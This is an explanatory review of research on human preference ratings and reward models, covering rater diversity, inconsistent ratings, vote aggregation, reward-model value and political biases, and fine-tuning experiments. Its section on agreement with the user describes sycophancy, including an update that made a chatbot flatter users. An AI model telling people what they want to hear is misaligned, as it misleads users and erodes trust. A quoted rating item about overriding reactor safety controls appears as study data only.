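InstructGPT's workforce was too small to show whether people from different backgrounds want different answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by recruiting 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They recruited 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, roughly matching the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 country studies, with quotas to stop the regions with the most Prolific workers from dominating. The participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

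Each participant described their background and values in a survey and then held about six conversations. Two could be about anything, two concerned something important to the participant, and two concerned something controversial where they lived. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so the scores reflect people's own standards more closely than ratings made under instructions like Apple's or xAI's.

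In the survey, most participants agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a model's alignment with values mattered, with individual ratings spread widely on both sides of an average of 54.

Participants in different places also preferred different models. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Preferences varied by subject too. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

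These differences are weak evidence about values. Models vary in style as well as in the opinions they express, and the ranking of the top ten changed a good deal when Kirk and colleagues drew different random samples of 100 people. Longer answers scored higher. Refusals scored lower, and so, to a lesser extent, did statements such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Together, the features of this kind that the researchers tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

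Some conversations began with the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when their prompts were effectively identical, so the differences do not arise only because people talk about different things.

The researchers also tested what would happen if one group chose a model for everyone. They drew samples of raters, found the model that each sample scored highest, and checked how other people had scored that model. Small samples were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less. In the American data, 100 men tended to make a worse choice for the population than 100 people from the representative sample. 100 white Americans made a slightly better choice for the average person, but a worse one for people who were not white.

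Kirk and colleagues collected these ratings in late 2023, and the models rated are long out of date. Researchers still use the ratings because there are few alternatives. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned for individual users, relies on the same participants' data and notes that few datasets have the features it needs.

### Which values the text mentions

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for values in the text of the datasets instead of in the people who rated it. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for papers on "human value" and grouped the values they found into seven categories. Five researchers then used these categories to label 6,501 examples from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In a trial on 200 examples, the researchers' agreement was 0.85, where 0 is chance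 and 1 is perfect.

Two categories covered about two-thirds of the examples: "information seeking" (wanting facts for immediate use) at 37%, and "wisdom and knowledge" (wanting to understand something) at 31%. Duty and accountability came next at about 10%. Well-being and peace made up 6%, and justice with human and animal rights made up 3%.

Obi and colleagues then trained a small language model to imitate these labels and applied it to three whole datasets. Besides hh-rlhf, they used OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and a set of instructions and answers called Alpaca GPT-4:

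| Value | hh-rlhf, preferred | hh-rlhf, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Information seeking | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Obi and colleagues worry that a model trained on so few examples about justice or rights will handle such questions badly. This is plausible for WebGPT, where 0.04% is about eight texts, but the 1.8% in hh-rlhf is about 6,000 texts, which may be enough to teach a reward model a good deal. A low percentage also does not mean that raters cared little about justice, since people mostly ask chatbots for information.

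The labels also do not show which side an answer takes. One user in hh-rlhf asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred answer suggested redefining women as "Wombo". The researchers labelled this exchange as civility and tolerance, while noting that its content was unethical. Similarly, an answer that calls the car ban unfair to drivers and one that calls traffic unfair to poor neighbourhoods could both receive the label "justice".

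The labels also don't show what raters preferred. In hh-rlhf, the shares for preferred and rejected answers are almost identical, probably because the two texts in a pair are the same conversation up to the last reply. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in a long conversation it may never have reached the reply raters were judging. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues classified only the first answer in each pair, whether or not raters had preferred it. The Alpaca data has only one answer to each instruction, so it contains no preferences.

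The classifier would miss some value judgements because it gives each text only one label. It would probably label "The council's heavy-handed ban cut traffic by a fifth" as knowledge, for example. People checked 500 cases and found its labels right in 84% of them, but it was weakest on empathy and well-being, which were already uncommon.

### When a reward model disagrees with the raters

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared raters' choices in hh-rlhf with the scores of two public reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One model was trained on three other datasets, which mainly concerned the quality of answers and summaries. The other was trained on those three and hh-rlhf. Across 160,800 pairs of answers, the first model gave the rater's preferred answer the higher score 57% of the time, and the second did so 74% of the time.

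In the other 26% of pairs, the second model scored the rejected answer higher. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance". They calculated the figure over the whole dataset, although their abstract seems to connect it with pairs where another language model disagreed with the raters. The figure measures how often one fairly small reward model contradicts the choices it learned from, not how many ratings are mistaken or how many of a chatbot's answers conflict with human values.

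To find out why the mismatches occurred, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to label each answer as helpful or harmless. It gave both answers the same labels in 73% of pairs, and people who read the data often could not tell the answers apart either. Where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one answer, they agreed with the rater's choice in 86% of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with the rater, but in only 34% of those where neither did. Some of the 26% may therefore be cases where the rater made a mistake or chose almost at random. The figure is also close to the 27% of comparisons on which InstructGPT's raters disagreed with each other, although those raters compared different text.

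A dataset can still teach a reward model a general value even if many of the individual choices in it are close to arbitrary. Before training on hh-rlhf, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text with the same other features. After training, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2.

### Whether a rating expresses a preference

Raters have to choose even when they have no preference. Survey researchers have faced the same problem for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people who answered the same question at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of rating:

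| Type | What the rater does | Example from PRISM | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Gives a score without having a preference, because the task requires one | Scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Scored a neutral reply about Kanye West as a role model 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the score with caution |
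| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task or does not read carefully | Scored a reply that only repeated the user's words 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real attitude, which may not be firm yet | Scored agreement with the user's view of people who lead insurrections 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from PRISM and *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They compared pairs of similar items rated by the same person and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms (36%). An appendix reports a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of about 44,000 pairs, but that count may include different models' answers to the same prompt, which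 a rater would have good reason to score differently.

The strictest test used only PRISM cases where one person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases the scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, these counts do not show how common each type is in the whole dataset.

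These cases also reveal little about opinions. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, other pleasantries or factual questions, such as whether one can bury a geocache. Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The rater who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have been ranking answers rather than scoring carelessly. PRISM often showed several answers together, so a rater using the slider to rank them could reasonably give the same greeting a low score beside better replies and a high score beside worse ones.

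PluriHarms tested whether wording changed people's judgements, using three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. Within a pair, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first may sound more like sabotage and the second more like an attempt to get more power, but it is hard to see why the second would be completely harmless. Only 5% of raters showed such a large gap between two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, so people seem to be more consistent when a question is plainly innocuous.

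Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall harm scores. For each rater, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. On average, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. In the abstract, they describe this difference as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half as much, or about 6.6 points.

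They also report that filtering reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation, panels of five raters voted on whether each prompt was harmful, with a cutoff score of 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the inconsistent half did. It is unclear how the 18.6% follows from these counts. Still, some verdicts depend on who is on the panel, which matters because developers often pay for only one or a few ratings per item.

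A more basic weakness is that the measure of inconsistency could count a careful rater as inconsistent, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. A rater who gives 30 to a mild description of children teasing a cat and 95 to a graphic one would count as less consistent than a rater who gives both 95. The "inconsistent" raters may have given lower scores on average partly because they were distinguishing mild prompts from severe ones.

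### Are unstable ratings still useful?

A rater who chooses answer A three times out of four could be said to have a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for choices that vary. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for constructed preferences when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. They do not accept it for raters who have no preference, or for choices that depend on the wording of a question or the order of the answers.

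Raters with no preference may do less damage than this suggests if they choose at random. Suppose that half the raters have no view on the car ban and choose at random, while 70% of the rest prefer the answer in favour. That answer then wins 60% of comparisons instead of 70%, and the reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41. If the model starts evenly balanced and s = 3, it will support the ban 77% of the time instead of 93%. The random choices weaken the majority's influence but do not reverse it, and in this case they make the model less one-sided.

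People without a view on the ban may choose the longer or more polite answer rather than choosing at random, and PRISM's participants did give longer answers higher scores. If the answers in favour of the ban happen to be longer, these raters will add votes for the ban. Hiring more raters would not help, because they would tend to make the same error. Ghafouri and colleagues are right that this kind of influence does not average out, and it is the stronger part of their case.

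Ratings also appear to reflect something stable about each person. *PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to individual raters were significantly more accurate than those based on consensus. This could partly reflect lasting differences in values and partly habits such as using only the top of the scale. To separate the two, a developer would need to ask some questions twice and in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 to 8% of items would add 5 to 10% to the cost, which seems modest for finding out whether raters hold a view at all.

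### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, including by adopting their opinions. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues traced it partly to preference data. They had a language model describe how the two answers in each comparison differed, for example in truthfulness or agreement with the user's beliefs, then tested which differences predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors.

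A model that learns this pattern has opinions that change with the user. Suppose someone writes, "I cycle to work every day. Should my city ban cars from the centre?" Raters will tend to prefer an answer in favour of the ban, or one against it if the user is a delivery driver. The model learns to agree with both people, and a test that never mentions the user's own view could miss this.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because it made several changes at once, we cannot tell from this episode how much the users' ratings contributed.

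How much raters reward agreement with the user probably depends on whether they wrote the prompt themselves. InstructGPT's contractors mostly ranked answers to other people's prompts, so an answer that agreed with the user did not necessarily agree with the rater. ChatGPT's users and PRISM's participants rated their own conversations, which gave them a more personal reason to reward agreement.

### Combining raters who disagree

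Even if every rating expressed a firm and honest preference, training would still have to combine the ratings into one score. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that when the data omit something that affects the ratings, such as who the rater was or what that person valued, standard preference learning ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule scores an answer by adding up the shares of raters who prefer it to each alternative.

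Suppose raters compare three recommendations for a city centre: a full ban on cars, a charge for driving there, and no change. Sixty per cent rank the ban first, then the charge, then no change. The other 40 per cent rank the charge first, then no change, then the ban.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each alternative | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A: full ban | 0.6 over B, 0.6 over C | 1.2 |
| B: charge | 0.4 over A, 1.0 over C | 1.4 |
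| C: no change | 0.4 over A, 0 over B | 0.4 |

The charge wins, although 60% of raters prefer the ban to it and would choose the ban in an ordinary election.

This happens because training fits the reward model by minimising a total penalty. If the data contain every pair equally often, that penalty is smallest when each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. An answer's predicted wins increase with its reward, so the answer with the most total wins must receive the highest reward. In this example, the charge's reward is 0.31 higher than the ban's, and the ban's is 1.24 higher than that of no change. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer the charge to the ban, when only 40% do. At s = 3, a language model that initially gave the three answers equally often will recommend the charge about 71% of the time and the ban about 28%.

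This result is defensible as a reasonable compromise, because everyone ranks the charge first or second, while 40% of raters rank the ban last. But the developer may not know that it has adopted a rule that favours compromise. The rule also means that the selection of answers for comparison can determine which opinion the model learns, which is harder to defend. If the developer's models had never written the "no change" answer, raters would have compared only the ban and the charge. The ban would have won by 60 to 40, and at s = 3 the trained model would recommend it 77% of the time, even though no rater's opinion of either option would have changed.

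The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. PRISM's sliders record some of that strength, but Kirk and colleagues warn that one person's score of 80 may not mean the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range would be a sign to the developer that raters may disagree, though someone would still have to decide what the model should say.

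No rule would satisfy everyone. In PRISM's American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared beside three others. Ouyang and colleagues concede that nobody can train one system to fit everyone's preferences at once. They suggest that groups with different values could use different models, but add that these models might still affect people outside those groups, and that someone would have to decide which groups get one.

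## What reward models learn to favour

Researchers can find out which answers a reward model favours by comparing the scores it gives them, such as its scores for the two answers about the car ban. It can score even answers that the finished chatbot would never write. The chatbot itself is harder to question. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) points out that a chatbot may refuse, give an answer that fits none of the options, or change its answer when the format of the question changes. Its answer also depends on the language model the developer started from and on the penalty for moving away from that model during training.

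Outsiders can't examine the reward models behind commercial chatbots. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that no major laboratory had openly released one. Audits therefore use open reward models, many of which are related. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), half of the top 30 entries in December 2024 on RewardBench, the standard public leaderboard for reward models, were built on Meta's Llama 3 family. Agreement among these models is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated ones.

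### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and symbols. Llama 3 has about 128,000 and Google's Gemma 2 about 256,000, which is few enough to test every one. Christian and colleagues did this, using a method they call exhaustive token search, on ten reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with each token in turn as the answer, then sorted the tokens by score.

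One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma ranked forms of "love" at or near the top, along with "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The difference is smaller than these rankings suggest, because the Llama-based model scored "LOVE" at 3.25, close to its 3.36 for "freedom". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.11 means that raters would choose "freedom" over "LOVE" about 53% of the time.

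The bottom of the lists is more worrying. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to scraps of computer code, but also to "homosexuals". To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users made about 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 items. They ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

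These visitors are not a representative sample, and they are shown pictures that the models are not, but the gap is very large. Christian and colleagues plausibly suggest that the reward model learns to mark down any mention of minority groups because harmlessness training data often mention them in rejected answers. In a search for longer answers, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring replies to both the question about the greatest thing and one about the worst thing. If the reward model had learned hostility to Jews, it would have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question, so this looks more like a penalty on the word than a judgement about the group. A chatbot trained on such scores could still leave out people its answer ought to mention.

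Some answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever. To find longer answers that scored well, the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. With one small Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring replies to "What is the worst thing ever?" stressed that the question is subjective. One search started from a sentence that already said this, but another started from a row of x's and produced a string containing "Never measurable, debated". If other reward models share this pattern, they would push chatbots towards neutral answers even where no rulebook required them.

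### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model, so it may keep some of what that model learned from its training text. The 2025 audit gave only weak evidence of this. Reward models built on the same base model ranked tokens more similarly, but the effect almost disappeared when the analysis also included each model's leaderboard rank.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly. They again used ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, and wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They took the answers from two word lists that psychologists had compiled and checked. One list covers agency (pursuing individual goals), with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion (relationships with others), with words such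 as "love" and "friends". The other sorts words by five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed, as expected if the scores reflect what the words mean. The effect size, Cohen's d, was between 0.40 and 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, and psychologists call a value near 0.5 medium. With bell-shaped distributions, a d of 0.4 would put the average of the higher group above about 66% of the lower group, so the two families overlap a good deal.

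Llama-based models favour agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Both families had more words about relationships (communion) than about achievement (agency) among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged five and none.

On the moral list, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question changed from best to worst, this difference clearly reversed only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both questions, which suggests that the difference comes partly from models scoring certain words higher whatever the question.

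The researchers looked for the source of the difference in the language models before any reward training. They measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each of 82 nouns as an answer. The same difference appeared in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text.

They then asked which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. As in DPO, the reward for a word follows from the logarithm of its probability under Llama divided by its probability under Gemma. Used directly, this measure is dominated by tokens that neither model is likely to write. For example, a stray symbol with a probability of one in a million under Llama and one in a billion under Gemma gets a huge ratio. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. If "Freedom" has a probability of 60% under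 Llama and 10% under Gemma, it scores 0.35 × ln 6, or about 0.63, while the stray symbol scores almost nothing.

By this measure, "Freedom" was the word Llama models favoured most relative to Gemma models. "Love" was the word Gemma models favoured most relative to Llama models, if a formatting mark is excluded. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with model size, so larger models probably have the problem too.

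Developers often build the reward model and the chatbot on the same base model, so a leaning in the base can count twice, once in the chatbot's starting probabilities and again in the rewards. Suppose the base model picks "Freedom" over "Love" 60% of the time, and the reward model has inherited this leaning and scores "Freedom" 0.4 higher. If training scales the rewards by s = 3, the trained model will pick "Freedom" 83% of the time, even if no rater preferred either word.

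### How far preference data can change this

The open models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They built reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same settings and data, and tested them every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, and then stayed roughly the same for the remaining two-thirds of training.

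They repeated this with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The amount of data mattered far more than its source, and substantially reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. This threshold comes from two small models and one pair of values, so it may not hold in other cases. When the researchers added a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, the gap between it and the others had not closed after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developer had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

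Other researchers have found that the starting model also has a lasting effect on finished language models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes training with every combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). According to Christian and colleagues' summary, the gaps between models with different starting points narrowed during training but did not close.

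The base model does not fully determine what a reward model favours, however. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and similar systems for social stereotypes. A model's base-model family was a better predictor than its leaderboard rank of how well it avoided racial and religious stereotypes. But models from the same family differed on gender. When the researchers changed only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's occupation, one Llama-based model clearly favoured "he", while two others showed no clear preference. They conclude that this preference depends largely on the individual training run.

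Preference data can also introduce bias. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained standard reward models on labels with a deliberate gender bias, and the models largely reproduced it. The inheritance results therefore suggest that raters have most influence on matters that come up often and consistently in the comparisons, not that they have little influence overall. Where the data rarely touch on a value, as is probably the case with freedom against love, training does little to move the reward model away from its base model.

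### Whose survey answers the scores resemble

Elle compared seven open reward models with two sets of human answers to see which people would agree with them. The sets were PRISM and OpinionQA, a collection of 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers broken down into 60 groups.

The reward model scores each answer to a survey question. The softmax formula turns these scores into shares that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Elle then compares these shares with the share of a group of people who chose each answer. For answers with a natural order, such as "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", the distance between the two sets of shares is the amount that would have to move between answers to make them match, multiplied by the number of steps it would have to move. Dividing this distance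 by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from one gives a score between 0 (no match) and 1 (identical). Elle averages this score over all questions.

Here is an invented example for the car ban:

| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Match with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 30% | 26% | 23% | 21% | |
| Keen cyclists | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.72 |
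| A divided suburb | 20% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 0.92 |

The reward model puts most of its weight on supporting the ban, while most people in the suburb oppose it. The suburb is still the better match for the model because both sets of answers are spread out.

On PRISM, which needed a different distance measure because the answers have no order, the reward models' match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for one built on the open model Pythia. Part of that range may reflect how widely each model spaces its scores rather than what it favours. Reward models use very different scales, and one whose scores lie close together will give the possible answers nearly equal shares, which are never very far from any group's answers.

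The order of the groups was more stable across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean that every model ranked the groups identically. The correlation was highest for income (0.91) and party (0.83), and close to zero for citizenship. People from the American South and people with less formal education matched the models best. People with extreme political views and members of certain religious groups matched them worst.

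Elle interprets this as a consistent bias in whose opinions reward models represent. That may be right, but the suburb example suggests another explanation. People with extreme views tend to give similar answers to one another, so any model with widely spread scores will match them poorly. Comparing each group with a model that gives every answer an equal share would show how much of the ordering this effect explains.

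Elle also tested whether reward models would match a group's opinions more closely if told whose opinion to represent. Some prompts began with a short self-description, some with an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and some with a survey question about the person's background and its answer. None of these reliably helped, and most models matched the target groups better without the extra text. A developer who wants a reward model to reflect a neglected group therefore can't rely on adding such text to the prompt. But most of these tests date from 2024, and newer reward models may follow such instructions better.

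### Truthfulness data and political lean

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model that learned only to prefer true statements to false ones would be politically neutral. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

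The researchers then trained their own reward models on four datasets of facts and falsehoods, which covered scientific facts, claims from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple statements that a child might know. They used three sizes of Pythia with each dataset, which gave 12 models. Eleven of these scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

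The lean varied by topic and sometimes reversed, which an average across topics would not show. The models trained on facts favoured left-leaning statements most strongly on labour unions. On taxation, both these models and the ordinary reward models favoured right-leaning statements. The models trained on facts also favoured right-leaning statements on the death penalty, by about 0.15 points when the overall lean is added to the effect for that topic.

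Political claims in the training data, the most obvious of several possible explanations, can't account for much. Fulay and colleagues found such content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training.

Style could also explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "not", a reward model could score both lower for that reason. To check, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on the simple statements, so style is the most likely explanation there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to the other models' lean.

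A third possibility is that some left-leaning statements in the test are better supported by evidence. A statement that denies or plays down climate change may score lower because it is false. This could explain part of the result on climate and energy, but it doesn't easily explain the result on unions, where the dispute is mostly about whose interests should come first.

The lean could also come from the base model. If its training text presents left-leaning positions in the same tone as established facts more often than right-leaning ones, then learning to reward facts would raise the scores of those positions too. Fulay's team left the source of the lean open. Christian and colleagues note this and say their own work identifies pretraining as the source of bias in reward models, but their experiments concern agency and communion, and none used Pythia or political statements. *Measuring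 Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It found that base models' recommendations for US policy were mostly left-leaning, though generally less so than chatbots'.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the aims of being helpful, honest and harmless correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. This could help explain why chatbots lean further left than base models. But the paper argues for this explanation rather than testing it, and it doesn't account for the right-leaning result on tax. The explanation also fits the models trained on facts less well, because nobody had trained them to be harmless.

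The test statements, which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote, may also have skewed the results. If the left-leaning statements were more natural or persuasive, a reward model could favour them for their writing instead of their politics. Fulay's team checked the statements for quality and relevance but acknowledges that generated text can introduce biases. Repeating the test with statements written by committed supporters of each side would help to show whether the writing affected the scores.

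In the closest later study, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on dry, factually defensible policy texts from think tanks, 147 from the right and 92 from the left. Each set moved the model's answers in the expected direction, and the left-leaning set also did so on questions about the politics of non-Western countries. This supports the idea that factual-sounding text can shift a model's opinions on other subjects. The study does not replicate the 2024 experiment, because its texts were about policy and the think tanks had chosen which facts to present.

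### From scores to replies

The political findings of these audits seem to conflict. Fulay's team found that reward models lean left, while Elle found that they best match Southerners with less education, who are not the most left-leaning Americans. The studies' different measures can explain this. A reward model may score the left-leaning statement slightly higher in most pairs and still have scores so evenly spread that a divided or mildly conservative group matches it best, as the suburb did in the table. Different models can't fully explain the conflict, because both studies included UltraRM. Comparing two statements directly is more useful for predicting a chatbot's stance, since training depends on which answer scores higher and by how much.

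Even so, a reward model's scores for single words or sentences are limited evidence of how it would score a reply of several paragraphs. A model that favours the word "freedom" won't necessarily favour replies that oppose the car ban, because supporters can write about freedom from traffic as easily as opponents can write about freedom to drive. Scores can also change a great deal with the wording of the prompt. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave a large Llama-based reward model pairs of actions, one morally acceptable and one not. It scored the acceptable action higher in 39% of pairs with one prompt and in more than 99% when the prompt included an instruction. Elle found that the order of scores was stable across many formats, but checked only one survey question.

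Gaebler and colleagues provide the best evidence that a political preference in a reward affects a language model's full replies. They built a reward from 89 weighted criteria, then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. For each question, they chose the candidate reply with the highest reward, and they fine-tuned a language model on the chosen replies. All three models they tried gave more conservative answers, including on topics left out of the training. This shows that scoring whole replies for their politics can change a chatbot's politics, but not that a preference for one-word answers has the same effect.

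The political audits also leave out answers that take neither side, which many developers want. Fulay's pairs contain one statement from the left and one from the right, and Elle removed the option to decline. Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 to a left-leaning answer about the car ban, 0.5 to a right-leaning one, and 2.5 to one that sets out both sides. An audit of the first two would correctly report a left lean. But if a language model starts out giving the three answers equally often, then at s = 3 it will give the balanced one about 99% of the time, and its users will rarely see the lean the audit found.

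## Training experiments that vary the opinions in the data

Training experiments give more direct evidence of what causes a model's opinions than audits of existing models, because researchers can change one part of the training and measure how the answers change. Two groups have done this with opinions on contested questions, and their main results seem to conflict. One found that preference optimisation rarely changes a model's stance. The other found that it can turn a modest majority for one opinion in the data into a much larger majority in the model's answers.

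### Fine-tuning on two public datasets

Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They fine-tuned each on either WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that another OpenAI model wrote. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither has a political purpose.

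The researchers tracked the models' opinions with 550 value-laden questions from the PRISM conversations, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At regular points during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities. A "no" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as support for immigration.

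Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 92%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases. Large errors are therefore unlikely, although both models might label an answer neutral when it takes no position but its wording favours one side.

Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca raised its neutral share by only one point and its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Models fine-tuned on WildChat were also more neutral on the other topics.

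These results match the content of the datasets. Among the training examples closest to the researchers' test questions, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supported the topic. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples that the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced answer. Much of the neutrality that models learn from WildChat therefore comes from GPT-3.5 declining to answer.

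### Preference data with and without a contrast

Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference optimisation to the fine-tuned models, using PPO, DPO and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model and largely stops adjusting once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. The preference data came from hh-rlhf and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored answers to a wide range of prompts.

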